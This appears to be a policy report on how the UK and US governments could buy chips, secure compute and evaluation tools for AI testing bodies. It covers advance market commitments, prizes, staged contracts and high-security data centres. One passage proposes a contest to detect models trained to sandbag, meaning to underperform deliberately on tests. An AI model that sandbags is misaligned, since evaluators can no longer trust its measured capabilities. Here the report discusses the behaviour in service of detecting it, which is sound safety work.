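Hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware" to qualify, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The detailed benchmark does not appear to be public. The choice of measure matters because a chip can be faster than Nvidia's but cost more per token, or use less electricity but run only a few kinds of model. The comparison date also matters. If the government compares the new chips with those on sale in 2026, the start-ups know what to aim for, but their chips may be ordinary by 2028. If it compares them with those on sale at delivery, the start-ups have to beat products that Nvidia has not yet announced.

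The government had promised to award the money in the summer but announced the winners on 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai will share contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). All three are British, although the June plan did not require the government to buy from UK-based companies, as Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes.

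No tender notice, payment schedule or division of the money between the three firms appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the firms receive anything before their chips pass the test. If they do, the contracts are closer to ordinary development contracts, and taxpayers carry some of the risk of failure. The government has also already chosen three suppliers, whereas an open commitment would reward any firm that met the standard.

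### Whether the firms needed the promise

Two of the winners raised money easily. Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion about a month before the award, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). The sum raised is about ten times the average value of the three government contracts. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, and completed another large round in August.

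This weakens but doesn't refute the argument that suppliers will not invest without a guaranteed buyer. Investors knew from November 2025 that the government wanted to buy such chips, and some may have counted on an order. Having its chips in a national supercomputer could also be worth more to a young company than the payment, because other customers can see the chips at work.

The state also owns part of two of its suppliers, OLIX and Fractile. The government's Sovereign AI fund invested in both, and the state-owned British Business Bank joined it in Fractile's November round. If one of their chips narrowly missed the benchmark, rejecting it would lower the value of the government's own shares. An independent laboratory could judge the chips. The government is expanding one, the Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new AI hardware on realistic work, but Sovereign AI plans to use it to vet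 companies and prepare their products for AIRR.

### When AISI could use the chips

The first of the new chips should be running in early 2028, a little over a year after the contracts, which looks optimistic. Isambard-AI took 22 months from the choice of manufacturer to its full opening, even though its chips came from an established maker and the university had already chosen the site. In August 2026, DSIT was still asking who could host the new machine, which needed a site with up to 10 megawatts for the first phase alone. It is unclear whether the government has since picked a site.

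Security certification may take longer still. DSIT would consider a host with a credible plan to obtain the required certificates by December 2028, most of a year after the first chips are due to start running. AISI might have to keep its more sensitive tests off the machine until then.

Fractile's founder, Walter Goodwin, named AISI as one of the public bodies that would benefit. The chips suit most of AISI's testing, which is inference. But specialised inference chips usually can't train models, so they would be little help in checking whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive further training. A testing body also wants its first results within a few days, and engineers could take longer than that to adapt each new model to an unfamiliar chip.

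For capacity the government needs sooner, DSIT has been preparing to hire a company to supply AIRR with commercial cloud computing through an existing framework contract. The supplier can draw on several cloud companies' machines, and this more ordinary method doesn't require anyone to develop new technology.

### The vaccine precedent

The best-known advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 Britain, Italy, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, and the scheme began in 2009. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, bought the doses.

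The donors wanted companies to build enough capacity to supply 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, received a share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on its first doses. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, which was 15% of the target, so each was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The top-up was $3.50 a dose, so it covered roughly the first 64 million of the 300 million doses that each had promised. The companies therefore earned about $7 a dose early on, when they were paying for new factories, and had to keep supplying at the lower price afterwards.

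In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments* that the scheme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. These figures cover the whole vaccine programme, so they do not show how many of those children would have gone without the vaccine if Gavi had bought it in the usual way.

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average about five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. That suggests the commitment helped, but the study compared only two vaccines, and they also differed in their manufacturers and supply problems. Kremer had helped to design the commitment, so he had some interest in its success.

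Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that donors had overpaid two rich companies for products they had already developed for rich countries. Pfizer began selling an earlier version of its pneumococcal vaccine in the United States in 2000, and the newer vaccines were close to approval when the scheme began, so the commitment is very unlikely to have caused the original research. A cheaper competitor, the Serum Institute of India, joined only in 2020, with a price of about $2 a dose.

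Kremer and colleagues accept that the vaccine was technologically close, and consider the scheme mainly a way to get factories built. The evidence therefore supports using a commitment to speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but gives much less reason to expect one to produce an invention. On this reading, the British chip commitment should work best for whichever of the three firms is closest to production, and will probably do little for a design that still has basic problems.

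### Prizes: the AI Cyber Challenge

A prize is simpler than a commitment to buy, because the sponsor promises money for an achievement and doesn't have to order anything. In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that automatically find and repair flaws in open-source code of the kind that runs power grids, hospitals and much of the internet.

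The prizes came to $29.5 million. DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each to take part, and seven finalists $2 million each. In August 2025 the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. More than two-thirds of the money therefore went out before the final, which let small teams compete without financing two years of work themselves. About 40 teams took part in the semi-final, and most won nothing there. Much of a prize's value comes from this unpaid work, so people who can't afford to lose may not enter.

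DARPA could score the teams objectively because the organisers knew where they had planted flaws in the code. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, so a testing body can use and alter them without buying a licence.

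NIST paid Analygence up to $2.1 million for a year's work on hacking tasks and knew roughly what it would get. DARPA spent 14 times as much and could not know whether any system would work, but it got seven different designs and a fair comparison of them.

A similar contest could suit some evaluation tools. A sponsor could turn AISI's sandbagging game into a prize by preparing a hundred models, training half of them to underperform deliberately, and paying the team that identified the most without wrongly flagging any of the others. The main difficulty is that models trained to sandbag for a contest may behave differently from a model that has learned to do so by itself, so the winning tool might detect the organisers' training method but miss sandbagging that a model had learned by itself.

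Prizes also do little to support maintenance. DARPA added $1.4 million to help teams get their systems into real use, but this kind of software needs upkeep for years. It can also become outdated quickly. Eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Mythos, a general model with strong hacking abilities. The finalists' systems used commercial models and could be adapted to use newer ones, but that work needs funding.

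### Research in stages

European public buyers often use pre-commercial procurement, in which several firms develop competing solutions and the buyer drops the weaker ones after each stage. In a hypothetical programme, a testing body might pay five firms £100,000 each to design a secure system for running agents, then three of them £500,000 each to build prototypes, and finally two of them £1 million each to test theirs on real work. The programme would cost £4 million in total, but the body could stop after spending £500,000 if none of the first designs looked promising.

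The firms normally keep their intellectual property, and the buyer gets the right to use the results. This lowers the price, because a firm can sell the product to others. But the buyer has paid only for research, so it must run a new competition if it wants the finished product in quantity. A firm that did well in the trials could lose that competition.

An innovation partnership avoids a second competition. The buyer chooses one or more partners, pays them in stages, and can then buy the result if it meets the performance level and maximum cost agreed at the start. The production award that can follow a Pentagon prototype works similarly, and both shut out firms that missed the first competition. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 has no separate procedure with this name, but buyers can design a competition that works in much the same way.

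Small and medium-sized firms have received well over half of the contract value in the pre-commercial procurements that the European Commission helps to fund, according to the Commission's figures. That is about twice their usual share of public contracts. Some of the difference must come from the type of purchase, since a small firm can design a prototype far more easily than it can build a motorway. The figures still show that the method is accessible to smaller firms, which matters in a field where small organisations hold much of the expertise, but they do not show that the buyers got better products.

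Britain has begun to buy AI research in a similar way. The UK government announced the scheme in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The scheme's budget has since grown to as much as £180 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. Officials set a challenge, British start-ups and smaller firms propose solutions, and the winners keep their intellectual property. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, and Sovereign AI expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million (*Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*).

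Two of the first four challenges are close to a testing body's needs. One is for hardware or software that makes public computing more efficient. The other, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for ways to assess and reduce the risks of particular AI agents, preferably automated ones. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that Doubleword received £2 million for an 18-month project to lower the cost of running models on British infrastructure. Arondite received the other contract, worth £3.1 million, for battlefield AI.

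Doubleword's project could help AISI a good deal, because tokens are one of its main costs. If the project halved the price of running an open-weight model, AISI could afford twice as many tests. But this market changes quickly, and prices may well have halved after 18 months without any help from the government.

### A specialist agency to do the buying

All these methods need buyers who can write a good benchmark or judge a prototype, and few public bodies have such buyers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* (2024) proposes an Advanced Procurement Agency to bring new technology into the British government faster. The agency would use challenges, pre-commercial procurement and joint development with companies, accept more risk than ordinary buyers, and test products early with their intended users.

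The institute mainly criticises the Crown Commercial Service, which buys common goods for the whole public sector, from office supplies to police cars. Only 14% of central government's spending through the service went to small and medium-sized firms in 2022–23. Until recently, the service rated it "very likely" that it could fail to deliver technology that met its own and its customers' needs. The institute also complains that buyers confuse a low initial price with good value and favour familiar suppliers, which can lead to vendor lock-in.

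These figures show that the general buyer has weaknesses, but not that a specialist would do better. The low share for smaller firms may partly reflect what the service buys, since large firms tend to win big orders for standard goods. The Pentagon's specialist office, the Defense Innovation Unit, is better evidence for a specialist, at least if it meets its speed targets. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with outside experts, ordered several vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew which would work. But it had a very large budget and was responding to an emergency, and a permanent agency would usually have neither.

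A specialist agency would need the same scarce engineers as AISI. If it hired them away, AISI would have less of the knowledge it needs to specify what to buy. The agency would also be an intermediary between AISI and the supplier, although AISI insists that the people who build a product should work directly with the people who use it.

AISI might not get much of the agency's attention either. The British public sector spent £393 billion on procurement in 2022–23, about 6,000 times AISI's whole annual budget. An agency that wanted quick results would probably start with hospitals or tax offices.

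A more serious objection is that the agency would exist partly to help the AI industry grow. Its staff would work closely with companies and want their products to succeed, which would make it awkward for them to choose the tools used to judge those companies. The institute also has a potential conflict of interest, since it has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle, which sells technology to governments. However, its advice to buy more from small firms would not obviously help Oracle.

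A shared buyer would still help pool demand. In the earlier example, seventeen agencies had to agree on one server, and someone had to collect their requirements, sign the contract and hold them to it. An agency could do this for hardware while AISI kept control of the tests.

### Matching the method to the need

A regulator that needs today's chips gains nothing by promising to buy them in advance. Nvidia already has more customers than it can easily supply, and a few dozen extra orders would not make it build a factory. An ordinary tender or a framework contract is quicker. Advance commitments are even less suitable for existing AI models, because each model has already been built and only its developer can supply it. To use one, the regulator needs the developer's consent or a legal power like the EU AI Office's.

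Evaluation tools suit prizes and staged research much better, since they are cheap to develop and many small teams can try. The choice between the two depends on whether the sponsor can recognise a good result. A prize works for finding planted flaws, because a program can count how many a system found. Staged contracts work better for tests of biological knowledge, because no program can yet determine whether such a test reflects real danger, and experts have to examine the method at each stage. Staged contracts also allow the work to stay secret, whereas a public contest would reveal the questions.

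Secure hardware is the strongest case for an advance market commitment. The sealed enclave that AISI tried with Anthropic and OpenMined still needs scaling up for the largest models. The British government's £18 million programme on hardware security funds research but does not guarantee a buyer. Testing bodies in several countries could promise to buy a system that ran a trillion-weight model at a stated speed and proved which program it had run. Defence ministries and banks also have secrets to protect and could supply much of the missing demand.

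The buyers would find it fairly easy to check the system's speed but much harder to check its security. They could pay experts to attack the system for three months, but a failed attack would show only that those experts did not find a way in. If the buyers paid in full on delivery, the supplier would have little reason to fix a flaw found a year later. A sensible contract would hold back part of the price for several years and require repairs, though the supplier would then need a larger order or a higher price to agree to start.

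## Two American proposals: a secure government cluster and a contractor-run laboratory

A server that hides a model's weights is little use to a tester who wants to change them. To change the weights, CAISI would need a copy of the model on machines it controls, and more people who know how to run those machines. Two memos from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, suggest how the US government could get both. In 2025, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed turning CAISI into "CAISI+", a much larger centre with its own high-security computing. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a laboratory that an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department.

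### Why the government would want its own copy

Outside testers of closed models mostly send questions and read the answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens this to "asking a machine whether it is safe". With its own copy of the weights, CAISI could retrain and inspect a closed model as freely as an open-weight one. Developers already give CAISI some versions with reduced safeguards, but CAISI has to trust that the developer removed the safeguards thoroughly.

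The government also has tests it cannot send to a company. For example, a test of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may contain secrets about such weapons, so the government has to run the model where it keeps those secrets.

Both kinds of work would make the site a target. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explained that a thief who has a model's weights needs only its basic design and some inference chips to use the model without restrictions. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a second copy with weaker protection.

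Suppose a foreign intelligence agency has a 10% chance of stealing a model from its developer and an equal, independent chance of stealing it from CAISI. The extra copy raises the total risk of theft from 10% to 19%. If the chance of theft from CAISI is instead 1%, the total is only 10.9%. But CAISI might hold models from several developers, and a single break-in could expose them all.

Even perfect security at CAISI would not protect the developer's own copy of a model's weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop a state from stealing weights. Until the companies improve their defences, this weakens the case for a secure government cluster, but not the case for protecting the government's secret questions, which the companies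 do not have.

### RAND's five security levels

The CAISI+ memo calls for Security Level 5, the highest level on a RAND scale that rates systems by the strongest attacker they could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
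| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Experts estimated how feasible each method of theft was for each type of attacker, and RAND used the estimates to decide which defences to put at each level. The experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought Level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Level 5 is therefore an informed judgement about what might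 work, and a building that meets it could still fail to prevent theft.

The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered very useful and others thought would badly obstruct legitimate work. Both views have merit in CAISI's case. At a limit of 1,000 bytes per second, a thief would need about 32 years to extract a terabyte of weights, and CAISI could send out a 300-kilobyte report in five minutes.

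But the records of agent tests are much larger than a report. One set of the hacking tests described earlier uses 50 billion tokens. If a tenth of that is new text, at roughly four bytes a token, the records would fill 20 gigabytes and take more than seven months to transfer out. CAISI would have to analyse them inside, probably with a second model that would use some of the guarded chips.

### Whether anyone can buy Level 5

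In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. By August 2026 it had concluded, in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), that a data centre built only to run trained models could meet Level 5 with proven technologies.

The later conclusion covers an easier task than the one an AI company faces. A company has to serve millions of customers over the internet and change its software constantly, whereas RAND's proposed data centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. It would be divided into separate zones and use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components do only what their design allows. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a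 similar approach, with a custom build, no networking and few staff on site.

RAND recommends that interested organisations start detailed design and prototyping, so a government could commission such a data centre but not buy a finished one. The government would bear the risk of delays and of flaws found late.

Fixed software is also awkward for a testing body, which has to adapt its software to new models. At Level 5, each change would need careful review, and staff could not simply plug in a laptop to find a fault. RAND's design is for inference, and retraining a model or recording its internal activity requires more software than that. A Level 5 site would therefore suit slow, detailed work on a few models better than testing new models in the week they are released.

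The CAISI+ memo allows for this by splitting the work. A small "air-gapped" core, with no connection to outside networks, would handle the most sensitive models and questions. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The government has since started to write standards for such buildings. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft co-written by CAISI staff, analyses threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. The draft responds to the AI Action Plan's call for high-security data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. NIST took comments on it until 25 September. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on a Level 5 standard, a RAND standard for Level 3 and CAISI's own framework.

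About 50 people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and public bodies take part in a task force on Level 5 outside government, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting. This work could make a CAISI+ site easier to specify, and suppliers may invest more readily if AI companies want the same equipment. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, security is simpler and cheaper to include when a data centre is first built, so a quick, lightly protected cluster might be expensive to upgrade later.

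### Are 128 to 512 GPUs enough?

The CAISI+ memo suggests that the secure cluster would need only 128 to 512 leading GPUs. It credits the estimate to unnamed "other researchers" who proposed a "Trusted AI Verification and Evaluation Cluster", and the original calculation is hard to trace.

The name suggests research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would repeat small parts of a declared training run and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart also write that efficient inference takes dozens to the low hundreds of closely connected chips, which is broadly in line with the memo's range. If the estimate comes from this field, it may describe a cluster for spot checks, which would need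 less capacity than one for a body that has to examine every important new model.

Memory is not a problem for inference. According to Monash University's *About MAVERIC compute platform*, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs has up to 13.5 terabytes. At that rate, 128 GPUs have 24 terabytes, enough to hold a ten-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight and still have more than half the memory free. Retraining takes much more. The usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-weight model. The 128 Blackwell chips could manage that, but 128 of the older H100s, with 10 terabytes between them, could not. (Cheaper methods change only a small set of added weights.)

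Speed matters more for long agent tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports about 14,800 tokens a second for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models on eight GPUs. At that rate, a set of hacking tests that uses 50 billion tokens would occupy about 45 GPUs for a week. The table shows how long a cluster would take to run tests of that size on one model in each of six areas of risk, which requires 300 billion tokens in total.

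| Cluster | At DeepSeek's speed | If the model needs five times as much computing per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GPUs | 15 days | 73 days |
| 512 GPUs | 4 days | 18 days |

DeepSeek's models are old by 2026 standards and use only a small part of their weights for each token, so the right-hand column may be more accurate for a large new model. But newer GPUs are faster than the ones DeepSeek used, and agents reread a lot of text, which takes little compute to process the second time. The lower figure in the memo looks adequate for studying one model at a time if the results aren't urgent. The upper figure would let CAISI test one large model within a few weeks, but not several at once.

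A larger cluster would mainly let the tester run more attempts at the same time. It would do little to shorten a single long attempt. A model that writes 5 million tokens at 50 tokens a second needs about 28 hours, no matter how many other GPUs are idle.

### The bill and the timetable

The chips would be a fairly small part of the cost. At the $68,000 per GPU that NIST paid for servers in August 2026, 128 GPUs would cost $8.7 million and 512 about $35 million. The CAISI+ memo estimates $155 million to $275 million to set up the whole centre, so even the larger cluster would be less than a quarter of the total. Annual running costs, with 80 to 150 technical staff, would be $67 million to $155 million. IFP's $84 million budget for a fully equipped CAISI is near the lower end of that range.

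These are the memo's preliminary estimates, produced during a six-month, part-time policy fellowship. The price of a Level 5 building is especially uncertain because no one sells a standard version.

The memo's timetable, which had a target of early 2027, seems to leave too little time for construction. The government would start buying the secure facility within six months, begin construction between months 12 and 18, and reach full capacity from month 18 onwards. Isambard-AI took 22 months, even though its security is much less demanding.

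CAISI's present budget is far too small for the project. Even the $20 million a year in Representative Obernolte's bill would cover less than a third of the lowest estimated running cost. CAISI+ therefore needs a large special appropriation as well as legal status, and Congress would have to keep paying for guards, maintenance and new chips after the building opened. The memo recommends a five-year authorisation, with a GAO review after three years.

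### Testing without moving the weights

A developer could instead let CAISI's staff test the model on the developer's premises. This would avoid creating another copy of the weights and let the staff use the developer's chips and software. But it could also expose CAISI's confidential information to the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' information particularly poorly. The government also could not use classified questions there unless the site had the necessary approval and staff with security clearances.

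Encrypted hardware, like the sealed enclave that AISI tried with Anthropic and OpenMined, could protect both sides. Scher and Thiergart describe how it could also confirm that a company has supplied the right model. The hardware computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the weights and code, and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. The tester compares this hash with that of the model customers use, and the two won't match if even one weight is different.

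In 2024 Scher and Thiergart noted that this feature worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time and could not withstand an advanced physical attack. Nvidia has since made it work across several GPUs, but chipmakers still generally don't claim to protect against attackers who can open the machine. Anthropic treats encrypted inference as one part of a broader effort to protect its model weights.

A bigger limitation is that both sides must approve the test code in advance. That works for a fixed list of questions, but an investigator who finds something odd will want to follow it up at once, perhaps by retraining the model or examining a different part of it. Each new program would need the developer's agreement. Encrypted hardware could therefore handle much of the routine testing of closed models, leaving retraining, open-ended investigation and classified questions to a government site. CAISI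 could then build a cluster closer to 128 GPUs than 512.

### A laboratory with an outside operator

The second proposal mainly addresses staffing. According to the laboratory memo, AI companies often pay researchers fresh from a doctorate twice the maximum salary for most government employees, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Staff at an FFRDC work for its operator, usually a university or non-profit, so civil service pay scales and hiring rules do not apply. The government generally limits how much of each salary it will reimburse, but the limit is well above ordinary federal pay.

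The operator also uses its own purchasing procedures, under the sponsor's supervision, so it can usually rent GPUs or hire a test designer without a full federal competition. Commerce could give the laboratory new work without holding a competition each time. The laboratory would still depend on money from Congress and would have no more power than CAISI to make a developer hand over a model.

To create an FFRDC, Commerce would have to meet several legal tests:

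- Existing organisations cannot effectively meet its research needs.
- The government has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work.
- Funding will be reasonably steady.
- The operator is autonomous, or a separate unit of a larger organisation. It must work in the public interest without conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

The first test is open to challenge because several FFRDCs already work on AI. According to the laboratory memo, however, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University serves the military, the centre that the non-profit MITRE already runs for NIST covers cybersecurity, and laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI for science. Commerce could save time by expanding the MITRE centre's role, but would then have to explain how general AI testing fits a cybersecurity mission.

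CAISI would supply the expertise for the second test, so the laboratory could not replace CAISI, and a weak CAISI would judge the laboratory poorly. The conflict-of-interest rule could exclude some of the best-qualified operators, since universities and non-profits that work on AI often take money from AI developers.

Commerce would also have to publish at least three notices over 90 days and submit its plan to the White House procurement office. The first agreement with the operator could last up to five years and be renewed. Recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. For example, NIST first announced the cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and signed the contract with MITRE 17 months later. A new laboratory would then have to recruit staff and obtain computers.

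The Federation of American Scientists memo describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. It could start sooner but would cover only part of Commerce's work. The memo compares the full laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million, or about $186,000 per person covering all expenses. At the $350,000 per person that IFP budgeted for CAISI, 700 people would cost $245 million before any computing. A laboratory with $130 million that paid enough to attract AI researchers would probably have fewer than 370 staff.

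The memo notes that FFRDCs have known faults, and that some have drifted into work outside their original purpose. The new laboratory would be vulnerable to this from the start, because its proposed duties include promoting exports of American AI, advising on export controls and training workers as well as testing models. The duty to promote exports might make it harder for staff to publish a damaging result about an American model.

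Critics also complain that agencies renew these contracts without openly considering alternatives. After five years, the operator would employ the experts and know the test software better than anyone in government, so Commerce could find the operator very hard to replace. Commerce could reduce this risk by owning the tests and computers and requiring the operator to use open software such as Inspect.

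Too much supervision also causes problems. The Energy Department increased its oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and people then complained of micromanagement and lost flexibility. Experts consulted by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs FFRDCs, thought the best sponsors decide what they want to learn and let the laboratory decide how to find it out. This division of decisions is harder to maintain in safety testing because the method often determines the result. Commerce could let the laboratory design its own tests but ask outside experts to repeat a few of them.

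### Private money or borrowed machines

Both memos also discuss the NIST Foundation, a non-profit that the EPIC Act would create. The CAISI+ memo treats it as a fallback if Congress provides too little. The laboratory memo compares it to the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and describes it as suited to funding fellowships and bringing partners together, but not to running large technical programmes for years.

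| Option | Likely cost | Time | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year | 18 months or more | Weights and secret tests on government machines |
| National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions to about $130 million a year | About 18 months, plus recruitment | Specialist staff and easier purchasing |
| NIST Foundation | Depends on donors | Needs an act of Congress | Fellowships and extra money |
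| Energy Department computers | Depends on the terms of sharing | Interim access within six months, under the CAISI+ plan | Classified computing and nuclear expertise |

A foundation could not provide a classified building, but it could still help a small centre pay for computing. A donation of $1 million a year would rent 38 GPUs continuously at $3 an hour, more than the 26 that CAISI might afford on $10 million.

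The Energy Department already has such buildings. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes AI work at its three nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, and names two of their supercomputers, Venado and El Capitan. El Capitan has more than 44,000 chips, so a 512-chip share would be little more than 1% of the machine. The department has also worked with a closed developer, since OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its models on Venado. (The AI companies' donations to the department's Genesis Mission are for science, not testing.)

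CAISI may need the department's help even if it gets its own cluster. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the CAISI+ proposal, notes that Commerce cannot itself originate some top-secret work, so CAISI would need secure rooms and computers at the Energy or Defense Department. The summary also suggests exempting sensitive company information from freedom of information requests. The law already protects trade secrets, but an explicit exemption might persuade a reluctant developer to share its weights.

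Borrowing has the same drawbacks as AISI's use of Isambard-AI, and some are worse. El Capitan is mainly for simulating nuclear weapons, and that work will normally take priority over testing a commercial model. Its chips come from AMD, so CAISI would have to adapt any software it had written for Nvidia's. Staff without clearances could not use the classified systems, and results could not leave the building until officials had reviewed them. A classified site also doesn't automatically meet RAND's Level 5, because protection equivalent to top secret is only one of the requirements.

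Even so, borrowing Energy Department chips is the cheapest way to find out what a secure cluster would have to do. A year of tests on a few hundred of them would show how many GPUs CAISI uses, how often it needs to change the software, and whether developers will allow their model weights to be kept in a government building. If developers refuse, a $155 million site could run only open-weight models, which anyone can already download.

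## Leaving the tools with private evaluators

A government could also leave most of the equipment and testing to private organisations and only supervise them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that this would work better than a public regulator. Stix wanted governments to own some equipment so that they could check companies' claims themselves, but Ball doubts that governments would buy it in time or use it well.

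### Why Ball doubts a public regulator

Ball thinks overseeing AI will require advanced AI. A good regulator would have models write new tests and use agents to monitor whether companies comply. But government agencies adopt technology late, for legal, bureaucratic and cultural reasons, and Ball thinks it is too risky to bet that reform will make them leading users.

Ball also argues that legislatures underfund technical agencies even when both parties support their work, whereas philanthropists are keen to pay for AI oversight. Companies may not trust an agency with their secrets. They need to exchange information about risks, but doing so directly could lead to an antitrust investigation, and a regulator might use what it learned against them. Ball considers a neutral private body a better go-between.

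Ball does not list hiring among the problems peculiar to government, because the British and American testing institutes had recruited able staff. The British institute, AISI, is also a counterexample to the claim about technology, because it built Inspect, which private evaluators then adopted.

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license several competing private bodies. A developer could choose one of them, which would set safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that a customer caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

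Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer the body had certified. Ball concedes that revocation is a "blunt instrument". If one body certified four of the five largest developers and missed a serious flaw at one of them, revoking its licence would expose the other three to lawsuits although they had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate.

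The idea of a market for regulation comes from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which Ball credits as a main inspiration. Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who had written with Whittlestone in 2021. In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government sets the results that private regulators must achieve, and every company must choose a regulator but can switch. Ball's version postpones numerical targets until there is better data on harm. It is also voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail the audit could stay out and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

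Even Ball's list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government before release, so that it can test them for national security risks. The government would need chips and software to run those tests.

### Export controls run on spreadsheets

Ball's main example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, including those on AI chips. In 2022, CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* reported that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Excel, and that the government databases they used to follow trade crashed routinely. Former officials said that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days to buy American technology, while the US government might take years to uncover it.

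CSIS estimated that modern data tools would cost $25 million a year for five years, based on similar projects at other agencies. It expected them to make analysts five to ten times as productive. Faster analysis would produce more suspects to investigate, so CSIS added $18.4 million a year for 48 enforcement posts and $1.2 million for classified office space, bringing the total to $44.6 million a year.

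Congress soon provided more than that, but not for software. BIS's regular appropriation rose by $50 million in fiscal 2023, to $191 million. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS used $26 million of the increase for a new office that protects communications supply chains. BIS's budget then stayed the same for two years. Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024) reported that when lawmakers asked the head of BIS in March 2024 whether it had the IT it needed, the answer was "an emphatic no".

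BIS asked for $223 million for fiscal 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Spreadsheets vs Smugglers*. The request included only $3.5 million to begin modernising its IT, a seventh of CSIS's yearly estimate. Congress kept funding at the 2024 level, and the White House budget office then withheld $20 million of it, or 10.5% of the bureau's budget. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes the protests that followed. Congress was only partly to blame, since BIS had also asked for little, partly because of legal caps on spending.

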